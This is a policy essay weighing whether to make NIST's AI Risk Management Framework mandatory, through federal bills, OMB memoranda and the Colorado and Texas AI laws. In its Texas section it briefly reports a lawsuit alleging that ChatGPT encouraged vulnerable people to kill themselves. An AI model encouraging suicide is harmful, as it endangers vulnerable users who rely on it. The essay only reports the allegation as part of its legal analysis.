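# Should the NIST AI Risk Management Framework be mandatory?

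## What the NIST framework asks for and how it is being revised

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guide to managing the risks of AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, published it in January 2023, and using it is voluntary. Whether a government should make it mandatory depends a good deal on whether the requirement would apply to federal agencies, the suppliers that sell AI to them, or companies in general.

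In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write the framework as a resource for organizations that build or use AI. NIST's roadmap for the project describes the framework as voluntary. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page, drafting took 18 months and involved more than 240 organizations from industry, academia, civil society and government. NIST ran three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

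NIST is not a regulator and can't inspect or fine AI companies, so following its framework is mandatory only if a legislature, the White House or a contract requires it. The framework's voluntary status also shaped how it was written. An appendix to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists the attributes NIST aimed for from the start, including "voluntary", "pro-innovation" and "non-prescriptive". Contributors commented on the framework as advice, and nobody asked them whether its wording would work as law.

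### Functions, characteristics and profiles

The core of the document is a list of outcomes, which NIST sorts into four functions. The functions contain 19 categories, and the categories contain 72 subcategories, the smallest units that a user can claim to have met. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the complete list in its *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* entry.

| Function | What the organization does | Categories | Subcategories |
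|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility, trains staff, keeps an inventory of its AI systems | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Writes down what a system is for, where it will run and whom it could help or harm | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks the risks over time | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides whether to deploy, ranks the risks, responds to incidents | 4 | 13 |

Govern covers the whole organization and is part of the other three functions, which apply to particular systems. NIST expects most users to begin with mapping, which should tell them enough to make a first decision about whether to build or deploy the system. It then expects them to alternate between measuring and managing for as long as the system is in use.

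Organizations are supposed to measure trustworthiness, which NIST breaks into seven characteristics. The first is that the system does its intended job consistently. The others are safety, security (which includes recovering from attacks and failures), openness about the system and who is accountable for it, output that people can explain and interpret, privacy protection, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. These characteristics can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse, which can affect how fairly it treats people. NIST does not rank the characteristics for such cases, so the organization has to make the tradeoff and justify it openly.

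The framework is deliberately general, and profiles are meant to make it specific. A profile adapts the framework to one setting or technology; NIST's examples include hiring and fair housing. An organization can also write a "current" profile of what it does now and a "target" profile of what it wants to do, then address the gaps between them.

The best-known profile is NIST's own Generative AI Profile, which NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* landing page dates to July 26, 2024, and describes as a set of proposed actions for the risks peculiar to generative AI. On April 7, 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a profile for critical infrastructure, which would help operators choose risk practices and then specify their requirements to developers and suppliers. It lists deterministic behavior, fail-safe operation, and graceful degradation under bad conditions as needs,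 which are much more concrete than anything in the framework itself. But the note only invites contributions, and there is not yet any profile text that anyone could be required to follow.

### One subcategory, two companies

Under subcategory MEASURE 2.11, fairness and bias "are evaluated and results are documented." If a bank and a retailer buy the same tool for ranking job applicants, the framework asks each of them to evaluate it for fairness and bias and document the results.

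The bank runs the tool on a year of its past applications and has an outside tester check the results. The tool puts forward 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women. The bank refuses to use it until the vendor can explain and narrow the gap, and it repeats the test every quarter. The retailer runs one test on sample data from the vendor and gets the same rates. It files a two-page memo and starts using the tool the following Monday.

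Both companies have evaluated bias and documented the results, so both can claim MEASURE 2.11.

Other subcategories go somewhat further, though less than one might expect. MEASURE 1.3 calls for assessors who were not front-line developers of the system, but they can be the company's own employees. MANAGE 1.3 calls for a planned response to high-priority risks, but the company decides which risks are high-priority, and one permitted response is to accept the risk. MEASURE 2.6 comes closest to a test that a system could fail, since it calls for the remaining risk to stay within the organization's risk tolerance. However, it covers only safety, and the organization sets and documents that tolerance itself under MAP 1.5.

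The retailer could still face penalties under employment discrimination law. GOVERN 1.1 calls on it to understand and manage its legal duties, but those duties and penalties come from discrimination law, and the framework adds only the memo.

That memo would be useful if the retailer had to produce it on request, because a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer could see that the company knew about the gap and went ahead anyway. The best argument for mandating the text as it stands is probably that it would create such evidence, even though it wouldn't make the retailer behave like the bank.

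### What a mandate would have to add

NIST deliberately left out thresholds, stating that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" because acceptable risk depends on the use and the setting. Under the framework, organizations should follow any limit already set by law or industry guidelines, and define a reasonable one themselves where none exists.

The framework sets no passing score. Users may apply all 72 subcategories or select some, and NIST warns that the actions under them are not a checklist. The framework offers no certification and names no body to check whether users follow it. The closest it comes to a strict rule is a passage on unacceptable risk, which says that development and deployment should stop if severe harm is happening or catastrophic risks are present, until the organization can manage the risk. The organization itself judges whether these conditions are met.

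A law that only required compliance with the AI RMF would leave an enforcer with very little to enforce. Someone would have to decide how many subcategories are enough, what counts as an adequate evaluation, and who reviews the paperwork. A detailed profile could settle some of these questions for one sector. NIST's roadmap also lists guidance on setting reasonable risk tolerances among its priorities, but NIST says its own role in that work depends on resources.

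Legislators ought to notice that the roadmap also covers measuring whether the framework works. In 2023 NIST described evaluations of effectiveness as a future activity, including ways to measure whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy. The benefits the framework lists, such as better documentation and clearer decisions about deployment, are therefore predictions. They may well be real, but predictions are a weak basis for requiring thousands of companies to follow the framework.

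### The 2025 directive

On July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a long list of recommended policies. One recommendation, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* entry, is that NIST revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change." The plan is not a statute, but NIST treats the recommendation as an instruction. A notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* of the framework lists the revision among the actions the plan "tasked" the agency with.

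The plan gives its reasons in its section on free speech. It argues that AI will play a large role in how people learn, work and follow the news, so government policy should not interfere with free expression in these systems, and the AI that the government buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas." This argument applies most directly to misinformation, because developers may suppress lawful speech if official guidance treats false statements as a risk to manage. It applies less directly to diversity in the teams that assess risk, and the plan offers no separate argument about climate change.

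Little of the material named in the directive is in the framework. Neither "misinformation" nor "climate change" appears in the running text of version 1.0. The Generative AI Profile discusses misinformation under the heading of information integrity, but the directive mentions only the framework.

The framework does refer to diversity in several places. Category GOVERN 3 opens with "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes are prioritized". GOVERN 3.1 calls for a diverse team to inform decisions about risk, MAP 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context, and an appendix lists diversity experts among those who help design AI systems. NIST could delete these phrases quickly, but it would need some care with GOVERN 3. Deleting the whole category would also remove GOVERN 3.2, which covers who oversees an AI system and in what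 role and has nothing to do with workforce diversity.

How much else NIST removes depends on how broadly it reads the instruction. The section on fairness includes the phrase "equality and equity", and MEASURE 2.11, the bias test in the hiring example, is based on that section. Organizations assess the environmental impact of training and managing AI models under MEASURE 2.12, and an appendix lists the environmental impact of computing as a risk that is new or greater with AI. None of these passages refers to DEI programs or climate change by name. If NIST reads the instruction narrowly, they all stay and the revision is nearly cosmetic, but a broad reading would remove MEASURE 2.11, the framework's only subcategory devoted to bias testing.

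Published objections to the change are more limited than one might expect. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), cautions that companies that have relied on the framework may have to supplement it if they still want to guard against the risks NIST removes. This is more practical advice to clients than protest, and it shows why the deletion affects voluntary users so little, because they can keep testing for bias.

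A better objection rests on NIST's own list of attributes for the framework, which includes being consensus-driven and updated through an open process in which all stakeholders can contribute. The White House settled part of the outcome before any such process began. A defender could answer that an elected administration is entitled to change its agencies' advice, and that the diversity language was a value judgment in the first place. That answer seems fair as long as the document remains advice.

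By early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the directive, NIST had not published a revised draft. Its website described the revision as under way in June and still "in progress" in August. (An executive order of September 29, 2026, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes, replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, and NIST is changing its communications to match.) Meanwhile, NIST released *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), about a different publication on technology risk, in October, and asked for comments on another draft in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) in November. NIST hasn't explained the delay, which may mean a more thorough rewrite than the directive called for, or just a low priority.

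### Which version would the law require?

Under NIST's numbering, a minor revision would turn version 1.0 into 1.1 and a major one would produce 2.0. Anyone drafting a mandate therefore has to choose between naming a fixed version and adding "any successor document", as federal bills on agency use have done. Drafters of state laws that cite the framework have the same choice.

If a law names a fixed version of the framework, the people bound by it can read everything it requires of them on the day it passes, and legislators know what they voted for. Federal regulations already work this way. When an agency incorporates an outside publication into its rules, only the approved edition applies until the agency adopts a revision. Congress can do otherwise in a statute.

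Fixed versions of an AI framework go out of date quickly. Version 1.0 came out two months after ChatGPT, and NIST needed a separate profile to deal with generative AI properly. A law that named only version 1.0 would leave out that profile and the forthcoming infrastructure profile. It would also preserve GOVERN 3, which would give federal agencies a statutory duty to prioritize diversity processes in their risk work, even though the president ordered them in January 2025 to shut down their diversity programs.

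A moving reference avoids this. NIST calls the framework a living document and expects to hold a review with formal outside input by 2028. It can rewrite a subcategory much faster than Congress can amend a statute. Before July 2025, the main worry about such a clause was that technical staff might add burdens nobody had voted for. The Action Plan makes it a concrete worry that NIST might also remove duties. If NIST took the broad reading and dropped MEASURE 2.11, the bank and the retailer would both lose their duty under that law to test for bias, without Congress having a say. A later administration could restore the subcategory, or add ten more, the same way. A legislator who voted for a successor clause today would be voting for a revision that the public hasn't seen.

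How much this matters depends on who is bound. A successor clause would give the White House little new power over federal agencies, because the president already directs how they use AI. Suppliers can partly protect themselves if their contracts name a version of the framework at signing. Private companies have no such protection, so under the clause an edit to a guidance document would change their legal duties.

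As a middle course, the law could name one version and let a designated agency adopt later ones by regulation, after public comment and with time for companies to adjust. The EU does something similar when it cites particular editions of its technical standards. This is slower than a successor clause, and the agency could still adopt a bad revision. But the agency would have to give its reasons publicly first, and a company that objected could sue. These safeguards seem worth the delay when the law imposes a duty on private companies.

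## Requiring federal agencies and their suppliers to use it

Since 2023, members of Congress have introduced three bills to make federal agencies use the AI RMF, and none has become law. The bills have nearly identical titles but different requirements. The 2023 bill would have required agencies to follow the framework itself and suppliers to attest that they met standards based on it. The 2026 bill would have NIST write new standards, some of which could later bind agencies. Meanwhile, agencies have to follow White House memoranda, which contain their own list of precautions.

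### The 2023 bill

Senators Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023) as S. 3205 on November 2, 2023. The bill would have given NIST one year from enactment to write guidance on building the framework into agencies' risk management. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, would then have had 180 days to require agencies to use the framework and that guidance. The council that writes federal purchasing regulations would have had another year to issue matching rules for AI contracts, so those rules could have come as late as two and a half years after enactment.

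Each agency head would also have had to bring the agency's AI policies into line with the framework, both for AI the agency designed itself and for AI it bought.

Suppliers would have faced stricter terms than agencies. Before selling AI to an agency, a company would have had to attest that it met NIST's new standards. Its contract would have required it to take "certain actions" consistent with the framework and to provide "appropriate access to data, models, and parameters" for testing, with NIST defining what was appropriate. Giving customers access to a model isn't part of the framework itself. The access requirement was probably the bill's most demanding provision for a company whose main asset is its model.

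The bill exempted national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence, military command and weapons systems but not routine business software such as payroll. The exemption covered agencies' use of AI, but the separate subsection on purchasing regulations didn't repeat it, which may have been a drafting error.

The timing was also a problem. Within a year of enactment, the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, had to study how applying the framework had affected agencies' use of AI. But NIST's guidance was due the same day and OMB's requirement up to six months later, so GAO would have been studying the effects of a requirement before OMB had issued it. That is a pity, because NIST had not measured whether the framework works either, and agencies would have been a good place to find out.

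Representatives Ted Lieu, Zach Nunn, Don Beyer and Marcus Molinaro introduced the House companion, H.R. 6936, on January 10, 2024. LegiScan's *US HB6936* lists the bill's referral to two House committees that day and no later action. The Senate bill went to the Homeland Security committee. Both bills died when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Who supported it

Many companies backed the bill. *Sens. Moran, Warner Introduce Legislation to Establish AI Guidelines for Federal Government* (2023), published by Sen. Jerry Moran's office, includes endorsements from Microsoft, the software companies Workday and Okta, the AI platform Hugging Face, and the engineers' association IEEE-USA, among others. R Street, a free-market think tank, rated the bill "cyber positive" in its *Cybersecurity Score* (2024).

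Workday called itself an early adopter of the framework and welcomed the use of federal buying power to spread it. A rule for suppliers costs the least for companies that already follow the framework, and it may put their competitors at a disadvantage. Workday could still be right, since a company that has used the framework is well placed to judge the burden. But its support is weak evidence of what the attestation would have cost a small firm starting from nothing. The sponsors seem to have seen this problem, since the bill required NIST to write profiles for small businesses.

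IEEE-USA praised the requirement because it would give agencies "a useful checklist", but NIST warns that the framework's actions are not a checklist. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made the stronger argument that the government often lacks the expertise to evaluate the AI it buys, and that the bill would build that expertise. Most of this benefit would have come from the bill's sections on hiring specialists and developing tests, which Congress could pass without mandating the framework.

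### What the 2026 bill changes

Lieu, Nunn and Beyer introduced H.R. 8819 on May 14, 2026, and the House sent it to the Science Committee. It appears to have no Senate companion. FedScoop's *Federal agencies would use NIST's AI guidelines under bipartisan House bill* quotes Beyer's statement, which repeats sentences from the January 2024 announcement word for word, although the bill had changed a great deal since then.

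Its stated purpose is still to require agencies to use the framework. However, in a March 3 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (2026), no operative clause requires this. The duties fall almost entirely on NIST, in this order:

1. NIST consults OMB and other agencies, then writes standards and guidelines, "including minimum requirements", for AI that agencies use or that contractors operate for them. It does the same for labeling synthetic content.
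2. "To the extent practicable", it keeps these consistent with the framework and writes them so that they allow conformity assessment, meaning a check by the maker or an outside body that a system meets the requirements.
3. When NIST's director judges a standard ready for widespread adoption, the director sends it to the Secretary of Commerce.
4. The Secretary can then make it binding on agencies under 40 U.S.C. 11331, the law behind the government's mandatory computer security standards.

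National security systems are exempt throughout.

Several officials could stop a standard. The director might never find it ready. Section 11331 lets the Secretary decide how far a standard needs to be compulsory, and it lets the president disapprove or modify one. The bill sets no deadline for NIST to finish any standard. Its only firm deadline is for a report to Congress, due 90 days after a study of existing testing standards, but that study has no deadline and depends on funding.

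The bill also drops the supplier attestation, the access to models, the purchasing regulations and the hiring program. A contractor that runs an AI system on an agency's behalf would come under the new standards, but a company that only sells software would have to meet whatever terms the agency wrote into the contract. The 2023 endorsements therefore shouldn't count as support for this version. Workday praised a bill that would direct "companies selling AI in the federal marketplace" to adopt the framework, which the new bill wouldn't do.

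The change does address an objection from the House's bipartisan AI task force, which Lieu co-led. In its 2024 report, as quoted by FedScoop, the task force found that the framework "only sets the theoretical baseline" and "is not a standards document". The same weakness let the bank and the retailer both claim MEASURE 2.11. The task force wanted Congress to support more voluntary guidance for agencies and suggested that NIST consider a profile for specific federal systems.

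Lieu accepts the diagnosis but proposes a different remedy. His text would have NIST write standards, using the framework as a guide, and then allow the Commerce Secretary to make them binding. A supporter of the task force's approach could reply that agencies should try the guidance first and Congress should decide later whether to require it. The readiness test leaves some room for trials, but NIST and the Commerce Department would make the later decision instead of Congress. On balance, Lieu's version seems better than a mandate to follow the framework as it stands, because it could produce a requirement that an agency can fail to meet. The drawback is that Congress would be voting for minimum requirements that don't exist yet.

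### The defense-bill amendment

In June 2026 Lieu tried to pass nearly the same text faster by offering it as an amendment to H.R. 8800, the defense authorization bill. Congress passes one every year, so members often attach unrelated proposals to the bill.

The House Rules Committee chooses which amendments get a vote. Lieu's amendment is on neither its June list nor the July list that followed. Under the July rule, members could offer only listed amendments, apart from formal ones used to gain debating time, so Lieu's never reached a vote in the House.

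The committee's lists don't include reasons. The amendment was an odd fit for a defense bill, since it exempted national security systems and would have mattered most to civilian agencies. The June list did include a proposal for *voluntary* guidance to the Pentagon's AI contractors on insider threats. According to LawAI, the previous year's defense act requires the Pentagon to develop its own standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, along with guidelines for buying new ones.

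By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Lieu's text could still get into the bill through the Senate or the final negotiations, but it would need a new sponsor there.

### What already binds agencies

OMB already sets binding rules on AI for executive agencies through memoranda, which a later administration can withdraw. The Biden administration issued M-24-10 in March 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21 in April 2025. OMB addressed the new memorandum to every executive agency, including independent regulators.

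| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI under the strictest rules | AI that affects people's rights or safety | "High-impact" AI |
| Main precautions | Impact assessment, real-world testing, independent evaluation, monitoring, human oversight | Impact assessment, testing before use, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals, public feedback |
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
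| Who can waive a precaution | The agency's chief AI officer, who must tell OMB | The same |
| Role of the AI RMF | Encouraged as a source of further good practice | Not mandatory |

AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Both memoranda exclude national security systems and let a chief AI officer waive a precaution if following it would increase the overall risk or interfere with critical work.

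The White House presented the 2025 memorandum as a break with a "risk-averse approach". But MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that it closely follows the Biden guidance, and Brookings reached a similar view in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. OMB kept the core precautions but dropped separate duties to look for discrimination, to notify people harmed by a decision, and to let people opt out in favor of a human. It also gave agencies that had missed the December 2024 deadline another year to comply, four months after that deadline passed.

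Neither memorandum makes the AI RMF binding. Much of what OMB requires resembles the framework's advice on mapping and measuring, but agencies have to follow OMB's wording. They can meet the April 2026 deadline by documenting that they have taken the required precautions. A count of compliant systems would therefore be a better measure of completed paperwork than of how well the systems work.

A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchases and applies to solicitations from October 2025 onward. Contracts under it must bar suppliers from using non-public government data to train commercial AI without the agency's consent, and must let the agency carry out its precautions for high-impact AI. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) adds terms on truthfulness and political neutrality for large language models. It doesn't govern the development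 of standards for testing AI for the public or the government, so it leaves room for the work that Lieu's bill would give NIST.

In March 2026, the General Services Administration proposed a standard AI clause for its catalog contracts, which many agencies buy from. The clause covered government data, American-made AI and incident reporting. Such a clause binds suppliers directly and doesn't need an act of Congress.

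Rules like these can be withdrawn as quickly as they were issued. In 2022 OMB told agencies to use only software whose makers attested to following NIST's secure development practices. This made voluntary NIST advice a condition of sale, which is very close to what S. 3205 proposed for AI. In January 2026 a new memorandum, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, ended the government-wide requirement and left the choice to each agency. By then, suppliers had spent more than three years preparing for or filing those attestations. A statute would give them more stability, which is one of the better arguments for passing one.

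### An agency buys a tool

Suppose an agency wants to buy a tool that flags suspicious benefit claims. The agency receives 90,000 valid claims a year. In a trial, the tool wrongly flags 3 percent of them, or 2,700 claims. Among the 5,000 valid claims that include translated documents, it wrongly flags 12 percent, or 600.

Under the current memoranda, the agency first decides whether the tool is high-impact. It clearly is if a flag usually leads to a denial. If the tool only suggests which files a caseworker should open first, the agency may argue that its output isn't a principal basis for any decision, and the minimum precautions then no longer apply.

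Suppose the agency accepts that the tool is high-impact. It tests the tool, writes an impact assessment, trains its caseworkers, gives claimants a way to appeal, and negotiates a contract that allows continued testing. These steps help the 600 people with translated documents, especially the appeal. But OMB sets no maximum error rate, so the agency can record the gap, decide that human review makes it acceptable, and start using the tool.

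If Lieu's bill became law, it would affect this purchase only after NIST wrote a suitable minimum and the Secretary made it binding. NIST might require, for example, that a screening tool's error rate for any large group be no more than twice its overall rate. At four times the overall rate, this tool would fail, and the agency couldn't use it until the supplier fixed the problem. NIST might equally require only a documented test, a requirement the agency would already meet.

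If a supplier runs the screening system for the agency, the standard covers that system directly. If it only sells the software, the agency has to meet the standard and will presumably pass the requirement on in the contract. In both cases, the 2023 bill would have required the supplier to attest that it met NIST's standards and to open its model to testing.

### The cybersecurity precedent

The government has made a voluntary NIST framework binding on agencies before. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014, mainly for companies that run critical infrastructure. On May 11, 2017, President Trump signed Executive Order 13800, which required every agency head to use the framework, "or any successor document", effective immediately. Agencies had 90 days to report on how they were managing their risks.

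The order quickly gave OMB a government-wide view of agencies' cybersecurity. In May 2018 OMB reported that 71 of the 96 agencies it had assessed (74 percent) had cybersecurity programs at risk or at high risk. Only 27 percent said they could detect and investigate attempts to access large volumes of data. These numbers are good evidence that a mandate can expose problems, but not that it fixed them, because agencies had to report within three months of the order, before it could have changed much, and OMB had no comparable group of agencies not covered by the order. Inspectors general had also begun to organize their annual security reviews around the framework before the order, so some of the change would have happened anyway.

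An order like this for the AI RMF would be the fastest way to bind agencies, because the president could sign it without waiting for Congress or for NIST to write anything new. But agencies that adopted the Cybersecurity Framework in 2017 already had to put specific security controls in place. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 had required NIST to write minimum security requirements, and the Secretary of Commerce had made them binding under section 11331, the same section that Lieu's bill uses. For AI, agencies have OMB's list of precautions but no technical minimums.

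Lieu's bill would supply that missing layer, and the history of cybersecurity gives some idea of how long it might take. The security act became law in December 2002 and gave NIST three years to set the minimum requirements. The final standard came out in March 2006, and agencies then had a year to comply. Lieu's bill sets no deadline, and NIST would be writing minimums for a technology that changes much faster than computer security did in 2002.

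## State laws that give companies legal credit for using it

Colorado and Texas both passed laws that offered private companies legal protection for following NIST's work, rather than ordering them to follow it. Colorado withdrew its protection in 2026 before any company had used it, and Texas's protection is narrower than some law firms have described it.

### Who has to prove what

A state law can require companies to follow the framework or reward those that do. One reward is a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes the company acted properly unless the other side proves otherwise. Another is an affirmative defense, which the company must raise and prove.

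Suppose an online lender uses a model to decide who gets a loan. Among applicants with similar incomes and debts, the model approves 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants. The state's attorney general sues.

| How the law uses the framework | What the attorney general must prove | What the lender must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The lender didn't follow the framework | Nothing |
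| Rebuttable presumption | The lender was careless even though it followed the framework | It followed the framework |
| Affirmative defense | The lender broke the law | It followed the framework and met any other conditions |

If the law simply required companies to use the framework, the gap in approvals would hardly matter. This lender could win if its paperwork was thorough, and a lender with a fair model would lose if it had no paperwork.

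The presumption helps the lender less than one might expect, because an attorney general who accuses a company of carelessness normally has to prove it even without the presumption. The attorney general could also use the lender's own records to rebut the presumption. If they show that a test in March revealed the gap and the lender was still using the model in October, they are good evidence of carelessness.

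With an affirmative defense, the lender bears the risk of poor records, because it loses on that point if the evidence on whether it followed the framework is evenly balanced.

### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) combined all three. It covered "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that make decisions about things like loans, jobs, housing and insurance, or are a substantial factor in them. Companies that developed or used these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

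A company using high-risk AI, such as the lender, also had to run a risk management program. The program had to be "reasonable considering" the latest version of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI within an organization), another recognized framework at least as strict as the act, or a framework designated by the attorney general. Whether it was reasonable also depended on the company's size, the systems it used and the sensitivity of its data. The AI RMF was therefore one benchmark for judging the program, and the lender did not have to meet all 72 subcategories.

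To earn the presumption of reasonable care, the lender had to do more than run this program. Every year, it had to assess the model's impact and check that the model wasn't discriminating. It also had to explain rejections to applicants, give them a way to appeal, and tell the attorney general within 90 days if it discovered discrimination. A lender with an excellent program could still lose the presumption by failing to notify its applicants. Developers had a separate presumption that depended on giving customers documentation and did not involve the AI RMF.

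The affirmative defense had two conditions:

- The company discovered and cured the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review.
- It was "otherwise in compliance with" the latest AI RMF *and* ISO/IEC 42001, or with another framework that was strict enough or that the attorney general had designated.

The "and" is easy to miss because the clause on risk programs has "or" in the same place. A lender that had followed only the AI RMF would probably have failed to establish the defense. Requiring the ISO standard as well made the defense harder to claim but easier to judge, because outside auditors certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 and nobody certifies them against the AI RMF.

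Both protections applied only when the attorney general sued under the act. Neither would have helped a lender if a rejected applicant sued it under discrimination law. Many banks would not have needed them, because the act treated a bank as compliant if its regulators examined it under AI rules at least as strict as the act's own.

### How Colorado replaced it

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with reservations and, as The National Law Review reported, urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. In a special session in August 2025, lawmakers postponed the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to a later update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024).

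In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the act in federal court under the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. On April 27 the court blocked enforcement with what Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls a temporary restraining order. The attorney general and xAI had asked for the pause together, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), so the order is weak evidence that the act was unconstitutional.

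Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on May 14. It drops the duty of care, the risk management programs, the impact assessments and the reports of discrimination to the attorney general. It also drops the presumption and the framework defense, and it doesn't mention NIST. The new act provides that complying with it is no defense under any other law.

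From January 1, 2027, the lender will have to tell applicants that it uses the model. If it turns someone down, it must explain the model's role within 30 days, let the applicant correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. It must also keep records for three years. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, the lender will usually get 60 days to fix it before a lawsuit.

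Industry pushed for these changes because it found the 2024 act too burdensome. Polis also pushed for them, and his working group developed the proposals behind the new bill, which passed both chambers by large majorities. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both the 2024 act and its replacement.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the bill removed important safety and testing requirements, exempted many of the industries most likely to use these systems, and left individuals unable to sue. The last complaint applies equally to the 2024 act, which also ruled out private lawsuits. The complaint about testing is much stronger. A rejected applicant will learn more about their own case, but no single applicant can see a 15-point gap across thousands of decisions, and the new act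 doesn't require the lender to look for one. State discrimination law still forbids unlawful bias, but someone has to detect the bias before the law can be enforced.

The repeal takes effect only on January 1, 2027, so the 2024 act seems to have formally come into force on June 30, 2026. Attorney General Phil Weiser had confirmed that he wouldn't enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and nobody else had the power to. Colorado's act was the most detailed American attempt to reward companies for using the AI RMF, but there is no evidence of whether it would have worked.

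The lawsuit could still affect the replacement, because the April order also covers any law that replaced the act in the same session. The order lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a further request from xAI to block enforcement.

### What the Texas act protects

Texas began with an approach close to Colorado's. Representative Giovanni Capriglione's first bill, filed in December 2024, included impact assessments and mandatory bias testing (Driscoll, 2026, *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*). After industry pushback, he filed a much narrower bill in March 2025, which became the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149) and took effect on January 1, 2026.

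The act bans building or using AI with certain bad intentions, such as encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. Only the attorney general can sue, and companies first get 60 days to fix a violation. Penalties run from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, with daily fines of up to $40,000 if it continues.

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* names the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile rather than the AI RMF itself. The profile is an odd benchmark for the lender, whose model scores applicants and doesn't generate text or images. But the act also accepts any other "nationally or internationally recognized" AI risk framework, which presumably includes the AI RMF. Unlike Colorado, Texas doesn't require the alternative to meet a standard of strictness.

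Lawyers disagree about what following such a framework achieves. Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (2025) lists substantial compliance as a separate defense. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a requirement for only one way of discovering a violation, which fits the law's wording better. A company escapes liability if it discovers the violation through feedback, testing, state agency guidelines or an internal review, and it needs a framework only for the internal review. If the lender found its problem by testing the model, it could claim the protection without following the NIST framework.

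The act doesn't define "substantially complies." The Generative AI Profile suggests more than 200 actions, and a company that had taken 150 of them couldn't know whether that was enough. The act also leaves open who has to prove compliance, while Colorado placed that burden on the company.

HB 149 also contains a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. The text gives it to everyone, including companies that don't use the NIST framework, although Driscoll advises clients that they can earn it by following the framework or by finding violations through their own testing. The presumption may not help companies much, since the act's prohibitions depend mostly on intent and none of them requires reasonable care.

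The intent requirement also makes the NIST protection less valuable. Under HB 149, a disparate impact isn't enough by itself to prove that a company meant to discriminate. If the attorney general's case against the lender rested only on approval rates, it would probably fail before the lender had to defend itself. If the attorney general found proof of intent, such as an email asking for a model that would keep Black applicants out, it is hard to imagine a court finding that the lender had substantially complied with a framework that lists fairness among its goals. A federally insured bank needs the protection even less, because following banking law is enough to comply with the act's rules on discrimination.

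No company is known to have used the defense. Driscoll found no lawsuits or penalties under the act by June 5, 2026. In the state's biggest AI case since then, Attorney General Ken Paxton sued OpenAI on October 23, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves (Klibanoff, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, 2026). HB 149 bans AI that intentionally encourages suicide, but both counts come from older statutes, one on deceptive trade practices and the other on protecting children online, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026).

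Texas can therefore pursue an AI company without giving it the chance to raise the NIST defense. The deceptive practices law is also easier to use because it doesn't require proof of the kind of intent that HB 149 does. This could change under the newly elected attorney general, who has promised more regulation and consumer protection, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*.

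### Other states

Lists of state laws that reward use of the AI RMF often still include Colorado. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards, but it does not name the AI RMF.

Under Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, if an AI system controls a critical infrastructure facility, the company that deploys it must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers the latest AI RMF or another recognized standard. The act gives the company no legal presumption or defense in return. The requirement is also light, since a company can consider the framework and then reject most of it, and the act sets no specific penalty.

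### Proving compliance without a pass mark

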